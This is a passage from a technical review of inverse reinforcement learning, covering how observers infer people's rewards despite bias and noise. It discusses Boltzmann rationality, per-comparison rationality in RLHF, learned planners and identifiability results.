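The researchers also make a more surprising claim, that fitting β can help even when a person's errors aren't random. They simulated people with biases built into the Bellman equation, as Chan and colleagues had done, while the observer still used a Boltzmann model. Fitting β reduced regret for people who were short-sighted and for people who cared mostly about the best moment of a route. But an observer who knew the exact bias often did much better, and for optimistic people the fitted β was no better than the default.

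The results depend partly on whether a β calibrated on one reward function carries over to another. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β was about the same for every reward function. For optimistic people it varied more, and when the optimism was extreme, the Boltzmann model fit their behaviour poorly under every candidate reward function.

Even with a stable β and a close fit, an observer can't conclude that he has inferred the right reward. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with a discount factor of only 0.1, β was stable and the Boltzmann model fitted well, but the observer still couldn't find the true reward function because all the candidates explained the behaviour about equally well.

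### Which question to ask

A robot that can choose what to ask also needs β to decide which kind of feedback would be most useful. In a demonstration, the person chooses among all possible routes, instead of between two as in a comparison. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative when people were fairly rational, but comparisons were more informative at low values of β, even with the same β for both. Someone who steers almost at random will probably produce a route that reveals little about what she wants, whereas a comparison can limit her to two routes whose difference matters.

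In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed β was 1 for all three underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, and using the correct values to choose its questions helped a great deal. When the default was too high for every kind of feedback, the correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing the questions.

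Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the grid was slippery during demonstrations, which made steering difficult. To infer one reward function, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four. Fitting β this way gave better results than the default for demonstrations and no worse results for comparisons, where people made few mistakes anyway. The gain was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

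The study had only seven participants, and its setup favoured the method. Participants knew exactly which reward function to pursue, and the slippery grid was designed to cause errors, so they had to cope with poor control more than with temptation.

Outside the laboratory, an observer usually can't tell people what to want. The researchers suggest that he could instead fit β to ordinary behaviour by averaging over possible reward functions. But his prior then sets the scale of the rewards, so if he expected rewards to be twice as large, he would estimate a β half as large. Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming that the expert's noise level is known. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) does so in its main results.

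### Comparing a chatbot's answers

Chatbot developers also learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these picks to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The reward model relies on the Boltzmann formula for two options:

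P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

Developers usually keep β constant. The value should make little difference, because larger reward scores can compensate for a smaller β. Using the same β for every judgement is a more serious assumption, since it gives hasty judgements as much weight as careful ones.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for each comparison. One of its examples is a famous puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. When asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

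For each comparison, a language model acting as a judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's pick. It estimates the probability D that the pick reflects a cognitive bias, and the formula for β is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

On the larger of two datasets, the researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. A pick with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch.

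Suppose annotators answer the Linda question four times and choose the biased answer three times. With β = 1, the best-fitting scores put the biased answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.10. Any other constant β only rescales this lead. But if the judge estimates a β of 0.05 for each biased pick and 0.95 for the correct one, the correct pick outweighs the other three, and the best-fitting scores put the correct answer ahead by about 2.6.

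To test this, Horter and colleagues took multiple-choice questions designed to provoke cognitive biases and simulated annotators who often preferred the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these picks, used it to train a language model with seven billion parameters, and measured how often the language model gave the correct answer to 2,900 new questions:

| Biased picks for each correct pick | Correct answers, β = 1 | Correct answers, β set per comparison |
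|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model scored 42.4% before this training. With three biased picks for each correct one, constant β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1, as expected if a constant β only changes the scale. Random values didn't help either. On the smaller dataset, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% for the constant values. This was 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

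The method depends heavily on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 points over a constant β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores tended to point in the wrong direction, and reversed the scores in those cases.

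In another test on the smaller dataset, β depended only on whether a question was likely to provoke bias, and not on which answer the annotator had picked. Accuracy was 9.4%, no better than with a constant β. Lowering β because people are unreliable on the Linda problem discounts the correct and biased picks equally, so the judge also has to identify which answer is the mistake.

It is reasonable to ask this of a judge for these questions, because they have correct answers that don't depend on what anybody wants, but the dieter's choice at the bakery has no such answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long documented that people choose less rationally. This defense is more convincing for the Linda problem than for temptation, where psychologists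 can document the lapse without settling which of two conflicting desires should count.

### Separate numbers for strategy and execution

Even a single action can involve different degrees of rationality. A man setting a table may know where everything goes but have shaky hands. An observer who models him with a single β would have to treat his shakiness as a reason to doubt that he had picked the right plates.

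*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses one parameter for the choice of strategy and another for its execution. The strategy is the sequence of steps, such as which objects to move and in what order. The execution is the path of the hand or robot arm through those steps. In both cases, a higher parameter means that the demonstrator more reliably picks the better option, judged partly by how short the distance travelled is.

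Their system tries to infer a task from one to three demonstrations. A model that processes images and text watches a demonstration and proposes possible explanations as short computer programs, such as "move the odd-coloured object to the top-right corner". A planner then works out the least effort each proposed task would have taken and compares this with what the demonstrator did. Explanations that make the demonstrator's behaviour sensible get more weight, and the model uses these scores to propose better explanations.

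In one example, the demonstrator moves a green circle aside before taking a purple one to the corner. Moving the green circle might be part of the task, but the planner finds that it was blocking the way. If the path had been clear, moving it would have wasted effort. An early version of the system assigned a cost of 80 to each step and used a strategy parameter of 0.05. Picking up an object and putting it down again for no reason would then add at least 160 to the cost, making that strategy at least e⁸, or about 3,000, times less probable than the direct one. Zandonati and colleagues chose 0.05 by hand because it worked well, so their model of rationality is more detailed but not learned.

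On 25 simpler tasks with three demonstrations each, the system succeeded in 59% of new scenes, compared with 22% for the image-and-text model alone. After three demonstrations, it identified the task more often than human participants did after one. Checking explanations against a planner therefore helps, but these results don't show how much of the gain comes from having two parameters.

The method can't infer a goal that nobody reaches in any demonstration, which would include the goal of the student who missed his deadline. If the demonstrator puts a mug in the wrong place and then moves it to the coaster, the system can treat the first placement as a poor choice of strategy. But if he holds the mug over the coaster and never puts it down there, the system gives zero probability to his having wanted it on the coaster. Zandonati and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for faster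 inference.

### What a positive β cannot correct

Lowering β makes an observer less certain, but it never makes him count a choice as evidence against the option the person chose. Suppose he thinks the dieter either wants doughnuts by a margin of 1 or wants to abstain by the same margin. After 90 purchases in 100 days, the odds that she wants doughnuts are e^(80β) to one, which is about 3,000 to one if β is 0.1 and 2.2 to one if β is 0.01. As β approaches zero, he comes to ignore her purchases and the odds approach even, but they never favour abstaining. Horter and colleagues overcame this limit only because some of the simulated annotators picked the correct answer and the judge could usually tell which ones.

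Calibration could even make the observer's inference worse. If researchers measured the dieter's β on a grid of coloured squares, she would probably do well, since the squares aren't tempting. An observer who used the resulting high β at the bakery would be more confident that she wants doughnuts.

He would do better to estimate β from her purchases at the bakery, but he would need to know what she wants there. If he knew that she preferred abstaining to buying by a margin of 1, her purchases would give a β of −2.20, and a method that allowed only positive values would push β towards zero. That value wouldn't fit how she drives or does her job, so no single β can describe her planner.

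## Learning the agent's whole way of planning

An observer could also learn the form of the planner from people's behavior, by fitting a model flexible enough to represent many ways of planning. In principle, such a model could learn that the dieter plans well at work and badly near a bakery, even if nobody had built temptation into it.

Shah and colleagues tested this idea in the paper that described the student and his missed deadline. They thought it almost natural given how common data-driven methods had become, but their results were mixed.

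### A neural network as the planner

Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map of the environment and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers imitate the standard way of solving an MDP. The network makes ten passes, each updating the value of every square on the map from the values of nearby squares, roughly as the Bellman equation does. Training sets how the nearby values combine, so the network can learn to plan like someone who underestimates risks or neglects distant rewards.

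If the observer knows the reward function and the demonstrator's policy, he can adjust the network's weights in small steps until its output matches the policy. If he has the weights, he can hold them fixed and adjust the reward function instead. This works only if he can calculate how a small change in the rewards would change the policy, which is why a network is more convenient than an ordinary planning algorithm.

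He can also adjust the weights and the rewards together, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means he needs further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They call this a strong assumption, because people may have special rules of thumb for particular tasks. The assumption also doesn't exclude the pair with every sign reversed, so they add one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

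In Algorithm 1, the observer knows the demonstrator's rewards in some of the tasks. He trains the network on those tasks, freezes it, and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest.

Algorithm 2 is for the case where none of the rewards are known but the demonstrator is assumed to be close to optimal. It generates random environments and rewards, computes the optimal policies, and trains the network to imitate them. It then uses the network to make a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards, and adjusts the network and the rewards together. The assumption of near-optimality is used only to set the starting point for these adjustments. The hope is that small adjustments will make the network fit the demonstrator better while keeping it close to a sensible planner.

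### Twelve simulated demonstrators

The tests used random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. A demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), and one was myopic. An overconfident demonstrator overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result, and an underconfident one underestimated it. All six also had a noisy version that chose its moves by the Boltzmann formula, making twelve demonstrators in total.

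Shah and colleagues gave each method 8,000 demonstrations. Algorithm 1 had the true rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 had no true rewards but started with another 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal agent. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then inferred rewards without adapting the network to the demonstrator.

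They scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The first column below shows the average score over all the demonstrators, and the other two show the averages for the noise-free and noisy demonstrators.

| Method | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
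| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (joint training from an optimal planner) | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Joint training without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Both algorithms did better on average than either fixed assumption, but Algorithm 2's advantage seems to have little to do with systematic biases. It apparently learned little more than how noisy each demonstrator was. An observer who knew only which demonstrators were noisy, and assumed Boltzmann rationality for those and optimality for the others, would average 85.7%, less than one point below Algorithm 2. For each of the twelve demonstrators, Algorithm 2 came within about 2.5 points of whichever fixed assumption worked better.

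Algorithm 1 did learn something about biases. Its largest gains over the Boltzmann assumption were on the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it scored 98.5% and 98.8% against 77.3% and 74.5%. These are the demonstrators most like the dieter. But it learned this from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, and it did worse than the Boltzmann assumption on the noisy overconfident demonstrator (79.2% against 84.1%).

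An observer can also score well despite many errors, because a demonstrator can stay on a square once it gets there. An observer who identifies the best square earns nearly the maximum score, even if he is wrong about the other six. Shah and colleagues suspect that this is why assuming optimality worked so well for demonstrators that were biased but not noisy.

### Accurate predictions from worthless rewards

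Joint training failed without the optimal starting point. It scored 2.6% on every demonstrator, with the same margin of error each time, which suggests that the plans based on its inferred rewards hardly depended on which demonstrator it had observed.

It was nevertheless the best method at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the mazes, left the rewards where they were, and used each learned planner and its inferred rewards to predict the demonstrator's moves. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator, including a version with an exact planning algorithm instead of the network:

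| Method | True reward earned | Moves predicted in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training without an optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Joint training without the optimal start also made the most accurate predictions for the other eleven demonstrators.

The predictions column tests the learned planner and reward function together, while the reward column tests how well an optimal planner does with the learned reward function. When a network and its rewards train together from scratch, the rewards only have to be useful inputs to that network. The network might move towards squares with low numbers, or use the numbers as a code for directions. An optimal planner would then head for the high numbers and end up in the wrong place.

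Ordinary training found a pair like this in these mazes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for such pairs but doesn't show that ordinary training would find one. An analyst who followed the usual machine learning practice of keeping whichever version predicted best on new mazes would have kept the one with the worthless rewards. Starting from an optimal planner lowered accuracy by about nine points but made the rewards useful.

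The exact planner had the opposite problem. It found almost perfect rewards but predicted only 25.7% of moves, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five options. Shah and colleagues point out that high accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good, but this affects every method, so it doesn't explain why the exact planner did so much worse than the networks.

### What approximate planning costs

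Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner brings some benefit, but that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner dwarfs it. Their evidence is the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact planner scored about ten points more than either algorithm. (In the text they give 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but in their table that figure belongs to a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turns. Joint training scored 88.5%.)

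The exact planner was also the right model for this demonstrator. Over all twelve demonstrators, it averaged 71.9%, well below both algorithms. It averaged 95.8% on the six without noise, about nine points better than the learned planners, even though five of the six had biases it did not model. On the noisy ones it averaged 48.1%, and it scored 8.7% on the demonstrator whose only fault was Boltzmann noise. So the paper's conclusion holds for demonstrators that are biased but never random, and it is badly wrong for noisy ones, which presumably include real people.

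An exact planner with the right amount of noise might have beaten everything else. A single number, β, sets the noise, and the observer could have fitted it without a neural network by using the tasks with known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues later did. The experiment didn't include this comparison, so it doesn't settle whether learning the whole planner is worthwhile.

Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. In most related work, researchers take a middle ground by assuming most of the planner and learning one part of it.

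### Learning what a person wrongly believes

A person may plan sensibly but be mistaken about how the world works. The student who missed his deadline planned well for a world in which papers take two weeks. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to learn such mistaken beliefs from behaviour. Their model of a person's decisions uses the equation

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

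where T is the set of transition probabilities that the person *believes* in, and the person picks actions by the Boltzmann formula. Ordinary IRL sets T to the true probabilities and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues first solve for T on training tasks where they know R, and then use this T to infer R on new tasks. They can't learn T by recording what happens after each action, because what the person expected may never have happened.

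An observer can't learn how an agent plans from one training task. If he has only seen her pursue a single target, he can explain every button she pressed by supposing she expected it to take her straight there. That explanation fails once he has seen her use the same buttons to pursue targets in different directions.

To apply the method to the student, the observer would need a record of earlier essays that he clearly wanted to finish on time. If he always allowed half the time he needed, the observer could learn that he expects work to take half as long as it does. When he starts a four-week project two weeks before the deadline, the observer can then infer that he wants to finish it on time. Without the earlier essays, the observer couldn't rule out that the student knew how long the project would take and wanted to be late.

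Reddy and colleagues simulated a user who moved around a grid with scrambled controls, so that the "left" button might move her down. Standard IRL assumed that she knew what the buttons did and inferred the wrong rewards. Once the researchers had learned her beliefs about the buttons from tasks with known rewards, the same IRL method recovered accurate rewards. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. The researchers' own algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but they report that this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to find.

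They then tested twelve people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their play best fit the belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. A computer then used the players' inferred beliefs to help them. Whenever a player pressed a button, the computer worked out what the player expected to happen and chose the action that would come closest to producing that result in the real game.

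With this help, players landed successfully far more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Each player got help from a model fitted to other people's games, which the researchers checked against one fitted to the player's own games.

The study shows that the model of the players' beliefs was useful, but it is weaker evidence that they held those beliefs. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player, whatever their beliefs. The players may also have understood the physics but lacked the time to plan with it. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the true rules may plan with simplified ones because the true ones take too much computation.

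The study with people also didn't test whether the method can infer human rewards, since everyone was trying to land between the flags. And the method assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* criticises this and other work on learning people's suboptimality for assuming that their policies are fixed, which is doubtful for anyone who is still getting better at a game.

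### Learning how much a person thinks

If people choose badly because they run out of time or patience, an observer can try to learn how much thinking they do. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. She goes to the orange star when it is easy to find, but in a maze where the route to it is just as long and harder to work out, she settles for the blue one. The Boltzmann model can't explain the change, because the true values of her options are the same in both mazes. A limit on how far she can search does explain it, and a system that accounted for this limit could help her by pointing out the first turn.

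Jacob and colleagues represent this limit as a budget b, the number of steps for which a person runs a search algorithm before acting. The observer doesn't see the budget, so he averages over the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) P(a | s, R, b)

The method then looks for the reward function and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most probable. The calculation is quick because the planning algorithms can stop at any step and still give an answer, so a single search of 20 steps also shows what someone with a budget of 5 or 10 steps would have done.

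Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents with planning budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, which all valued the exits of a maze in the same way. The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. Some must also have come from randomness in the agents' choices, but if the suggestion is even partly right, the rewards were harder to recover than the budgets. The conditions were also ideal, because the agents planned exactly as the observer assumed.

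With real people, the budget model barely improved predictions. In one dataset, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out, and a larger budget meant thinking harder about how the other person would understand the words. The budget model identified the right colour 84.0% of the time when the researchers grouped players by skill, compared with 83.9% for the Boltzmann version, and did slightly worse than that version when they grouped games by difficulty. In chess, with players grouped by rating, it predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for a rival model in which players differed in how far they relied on their first instincts.

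The inferred budgets were larger for stronger chess players, for players who faced stronger opponents, and for games that allowed more time per move. The last result is a good check on the model, because players have less time to think in faster games. It suggests that the budgets measure something about how people plan, rather than just improving the fit.

But chess avoids the hard part of IRL, because the observer can assume that both players want to win. Jacob and colleagues also trained a network on about six million moves to evaluate positions before they fitted the budgets, rather than learning everything together. In every task, they chose the search algorithm by hand. A budget can describe someone who would choose better if she thought for longer, but the dieter may have thought about doughnuts for years, and more thought may not change what she chooses.

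### More detailed planners in recent work

Kim and colleagues' study of pedestrians and drivers, in which planning depth varies, is one of the few recent attempts to infer both a reward function and a way of planning from human behaviour. They too worked in stages, first learning the reward function and the planners, then the weights on the different planning depths. When they trained the components together, the model imitated people less well.

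Their model attributes some behaviour to planning that a simpler model might attribute to preferences. They divided the pedestrians' situations into ten groups, according to where on the road the person was and how close the cars were. The inferred reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten groups, but the participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them, and the model's own policy did so in four. According to the model, then, people often wait because of how they plan, even though the immediate reward favours moving. That is plausible at a road crossing, but it doesn't show that the model separates planning from reward correctly.

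*Robots That Know What to Ask* takes a smaller step beyond a single β by giving each feature of a task its own rationality value. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may take great care not to spill it but pay no attention to how close the robot's arm comes to a vase. An observer using one β for everything may conclude that she doesn't care about the vase. In this method, the robot directs her attention to the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations. The model assumes that only her attention has changed between rounds, not her reward function. The researchers tune the high and low rationality values on simulated feedback, so this part of the planner isn't learned from the person.

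Banerjee and colleagues left joint inference of rewards and attentional biases to future work, but they also showed why an observer might want to attempt it. They simulated 100 drives by someone who tends to overlook ice, and fitted them with ordinary IRL, which assumes that drivers notice everything. The method could add a reward for driving on ice between traffic cones and adjust the noise and the discount factor, but the best fit was still poor. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted policy mostly crossed the first one and sometimes failed to reach the goal. When the reward function can take only a few forms, a poor fit may therefore reveal that the assumed planner is wrong. A more flexible reward function would probably have made the error harder to detect.

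### Models that predict people without a reward

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduces Centaur, a much larger learned model of human choice. Its developers took a language model and trained it further on the results of 160 psychology experiments, which include more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

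Centaur predicts what a person will do from a description of a situation, but it has no separate reward function, so it isn't the learned planner that Shah and colleagues were looking for. Like the complete table of choices that Christiano imagined, even a perfect version of Centaur wouldn't show which of the dieter's choices were mistakes.

The actual Centaur is also less accurate than its predictions of single choices suggest. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on three tasks. Centaur did well at predicting a person's next choice from her real choices up to that point, but when it produced a whole sequence of choices by itself, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Its errors can build up over such a sequence because there are no real choices to correct them.

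The two tests can rank models differently. In the study by Kim and colleagues, behavioural cloning, which also has no reward function, correctly predicted the most individual actions. When the models played whole episodes by themselves, the model with a reward function and varying foresight came slightly closer to the participants' success rates. Its average error was 17.8 percentage points for pedestrians and 11.9 for drivers, compared with 19.0 and 14.1 for behavioural cloning. The difference for pedestrians is within the variation between training runs.

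Other critics dispute that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms, and argues that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar concerns about treating human-like behaviour as a sign of human-like mechanisms, but acknowledges that Centaur's internal representations seem to become more aligned with human behaviour during training. These critics are interested in how people think, not what they want, but an observer looking for preferences inside Centaur would have the same problem, because nothing in its training requires it to represent a person's wants separately from her mistakes.

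Centaur could still provide useful data about planners. When people play for points in an experiment, the researcher knows roughly what they are trying to get. The researcher could change the number of points in the description, use Centaur to predict what people would then choose, and estimate how their choices depend on their rewards. This would be a version of Algorithm 1, with the points as the known rewards and far more varied tasks than any maze.

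To use the resulting planner elsewhere, he would have to assume that people plan the same way there as in the laboratory. Shah and colleagues assumed this only for similar environments, and a bakery is as different from an experiment with points as it is from a grid of coloured squares.

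## How much more observation can settle

An observer can assume that the planner belongs to some family, such as the optimal or Boltzmann-rational planners, instead of trying to learn it. The reward function is then identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one that fits. Whether it is identifiable depends on the family the observer assumes and on whether he watches the agent in one environment or several.

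### Experiments on an optimal agent

Amin and Singh study an optimal agent whose environment an observer can change. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y that lies on the way. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the observer learns that y is rewarding too, and learns something about how the two rewards compare.

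An observer with complete control over the transitions can do this systematically. He first finds the best and worst states by offering choices in which one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to another candidate. He can test many pairs at once, so each experiment halves the list of candidates. For every other state s, he then offers a choice between staying in s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, s is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. Each further experiment halves the uncertainty about α for every state at once. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes about 20 experiments.

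If the agent cares about anything, this leaves only the zero point and unit of the scale unknown. Amin and Singh admit that such complete control is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer who can only build walls. They simulated an agent in a ten-by-ten maze where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used observations from only one maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square, so it couldn't reliably distinguish the large reward from the small ones.

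### The same experiments with an unknown planner

These results depend on the agent being optimal. Suppose an agent values three states at 0, 0.3 and 1 but always picks whatever it values least. The observer mistakes its worst state for its best and then infers values of 1, 0.7 and 0 from the gambles, which exactly reverses the agent's preferences. No further experiment would correct the mistake, because Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair produces the same policy in every environment.

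More ordinary biases are easier to detect. Suppose the agent has the illusion of control that Chan and colleagues modelled, with n = 2, so it treats a 60% chance as if it were 69%. A state worth 0.7 then seems about as good to it as a 60% chance of the best state, and an observer who assumes the agent is optimal infers a value of 0.6. The observer can test this by offering an even gamble between this state and the worst one. An optimal agent that valued the state at 0.6 would treat the gamble like a 30% chance of the best state, but the biased agent treats it like a 42% chance, which contradicts the optimality model. An observer who allows for distorted probabilities can use the same choices to estimate n and correct the inferred reward.

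More observation can therefore refute an assumed planner, but only if the true one behaves differently somewhere.

### What a noisy agent reveals

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows exactly which reward functions fit a noisy agent's policy. The agent follows the causal entropy model, in which λ, the weight on the bonus for random choices, plays the same role as 1/β in the Boltzmann model.

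They take a policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function makes π the agent's policy and v(s) the value of being in state s:

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

With enough data, the observer can estimate π and the transition probabilities, but nothing he sees determines v, which leaves one free number for each state.

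With a single state this does no harm. Suppose that lunch has no effect on tomorrow and that the woman picks cake nine times in ten, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Every action leads back to the same state, so the terms in v add up to (1 − γ)v:

R(cake) = ln 0.9 + 0.1v = −0.105 + 0.1v

R(salad) = ln 0.1 + 0.1v = −2.303 + 0.1v

Changing v shifts both rewards by the same amount, so cake is worth 2.20 more than salad whatever v is, and the shift doesn't affect any choice. The gap still depends on λ, as it did on β, and Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows both λ and γ.

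The free numbers matter more in the full canteen, where cake leaves her sluggish half the time. With the original rewards, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, she picks cake on 44% of days, fresh or sluggish. As before, write g for how much more she enjoys cake than salad, and c for what a sluggish day costs her. The formula gives

g = 0.45c − 0.25

The observer had only an inequality when the woman was optimal and ate salad every day. Now that her choices are noisy, he has an equation, but it has two unknowns. She may love cake and strongly dislike being sluggish the next morning (g = 2, c = 5), or she may slightly prefer salad and not mind being sluggish (g = −0.25, c = 0).

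### A second environment

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a reward function up to a constant from two agents that share it, if the agents have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities, and their situations differ sufficiently.

Suppose a colleague has the same tastes as the woman but a γ of 0.5. She picks cake on 68% of days, which gives

g = 0.25c + 0.75

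The only solution to both equations is c = 5 and g = 2. The observer can instead watch the woman herself in the canteen with the lighter cake, which never leaves anyone sluggish. She picks cake there on 88% of days, and those odds give g = 2 directly.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show how to check whether two situations differ enough by testing the rank of a matrix built from the transition tables and discount factors. When only the discount factor varies, the situations pass if the agents' actions have varied enough effects on which state comes next, as they do in the canteen example.

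An environment fails the test if part of it changes independently of everything else, including what the agent does. Suppose the woman enjoys both lunches less when it rains. Her choice stays the same, so Rolland and colleagues' result implies that observing any number of agents would not reveal how much she dislikes rain. An observer doesn't need to know this to pick her lunch, but might need it to plan a trip for her. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward learned from two environments is good enough for a third, even if it isn't fully identified.

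Passing the test doesn't make the inference practical. Cao and colleagues warn that it may be very sensitive to errors in the estimated policies. To estimate c with a standard error of 1, the observer would need to observe about 220 of each woman's lunches if their discount factors were 0.9 and 0.5, but about 325,000 if they were 0.9 and 0.89.

The method also requires knowing how carefully people choose in each place. If λ is unknown but the same everywhere, g and c both scale with it, which only changes the units. But suppose the woman chooses four times as carefully in the canteen with the lighter cake, so that λ is 0.25 there and 1 in the original canteen. Her choices then imply g = 0.5 and c = 1.67, but an observer who assumes equal care will infer 2 and 5. If a third canteen offers a cake that leaves her sluggish two days in five, that observer will recommend it, although she would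 be better off with salad.

A known end date can sometimes replace the extra environment. If the woman is about to leave her job and nothing after her last lunch counts, the observer can infer g from her odds on the last day and g − 0.45c from her odds the day before. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that stay the same over time. The observer has to know what the final state is worth to her. He might get this wrong if she will be sluggish on the first day of her holiday.

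### An unknown discount factor

The formula gives a reward function for every discount factor γ from 0 up to 1, so observing behavior in one environment can't determine γ either. The woman who picks cake on 44% of days may have a γ of 0.9 and love cake, or a γ of 0 and slightly prefer salad.

In 1994, the economist John Rust showed that data on dynamic discrete choice don't identify the discount factor without further restrictions. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that the data determine the rest of the model if the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden shocks, and the reward of one reference action in every state.

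Fixing the reward of one action can lead to wrong predictions, even when it is meant only to set the scale. An analyst who sets the reward of salad to zero on both fresh and sluggish days assumes that sluggishness does not make the woman worse off. He infers g = −0.25 and fits her behaviour perfectly. But when the lighter cake becomes available, he predicts that she will pick it on 44% of days, half as often as she does.

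Economists often try to identify the discount factor by using a variable that affects the future but not the present reward. For example, two cakes might taste the same to someone, but one leaves her sluggish the next day. She would choose between them at random if she ignored the future, so a preference for the other cake shows that she cares about the next day. But this inference depends on knowing that the cakes taste the same to her, and her choices between them can't establish that.

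### What each standard model leaves open

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the remaining ambiguity for all three standard planners. It lets the reward depend on both the action and the state that follows it. This adds a kind of ambiguity that Cao and colleagues' setting excludes, because an observer can shift reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. A cake worth 3 on average could be worth 13 if the woman wakes up fresh and −7 if she wakes up sluggish.

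| Assumed planner | What the policy leaves undetermined | What it determines in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping, and shifts between outcomes | The ranking of all policies |
| Causal entropy | Shaping, and shifts between outcomes | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal, sometimes taking every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Which policies are best |
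| Optimal, with ties broken in some other way | More than this | Not always even which policies are best |

The ambiguity is harmless for noisy agents as long as the environment doesn't change, but for optimal agents it may matter even then. For example, a woman who always takes salad from a menu of salad, cake and soup hasn't shown whether she would want cake or soup if the salad ran out.

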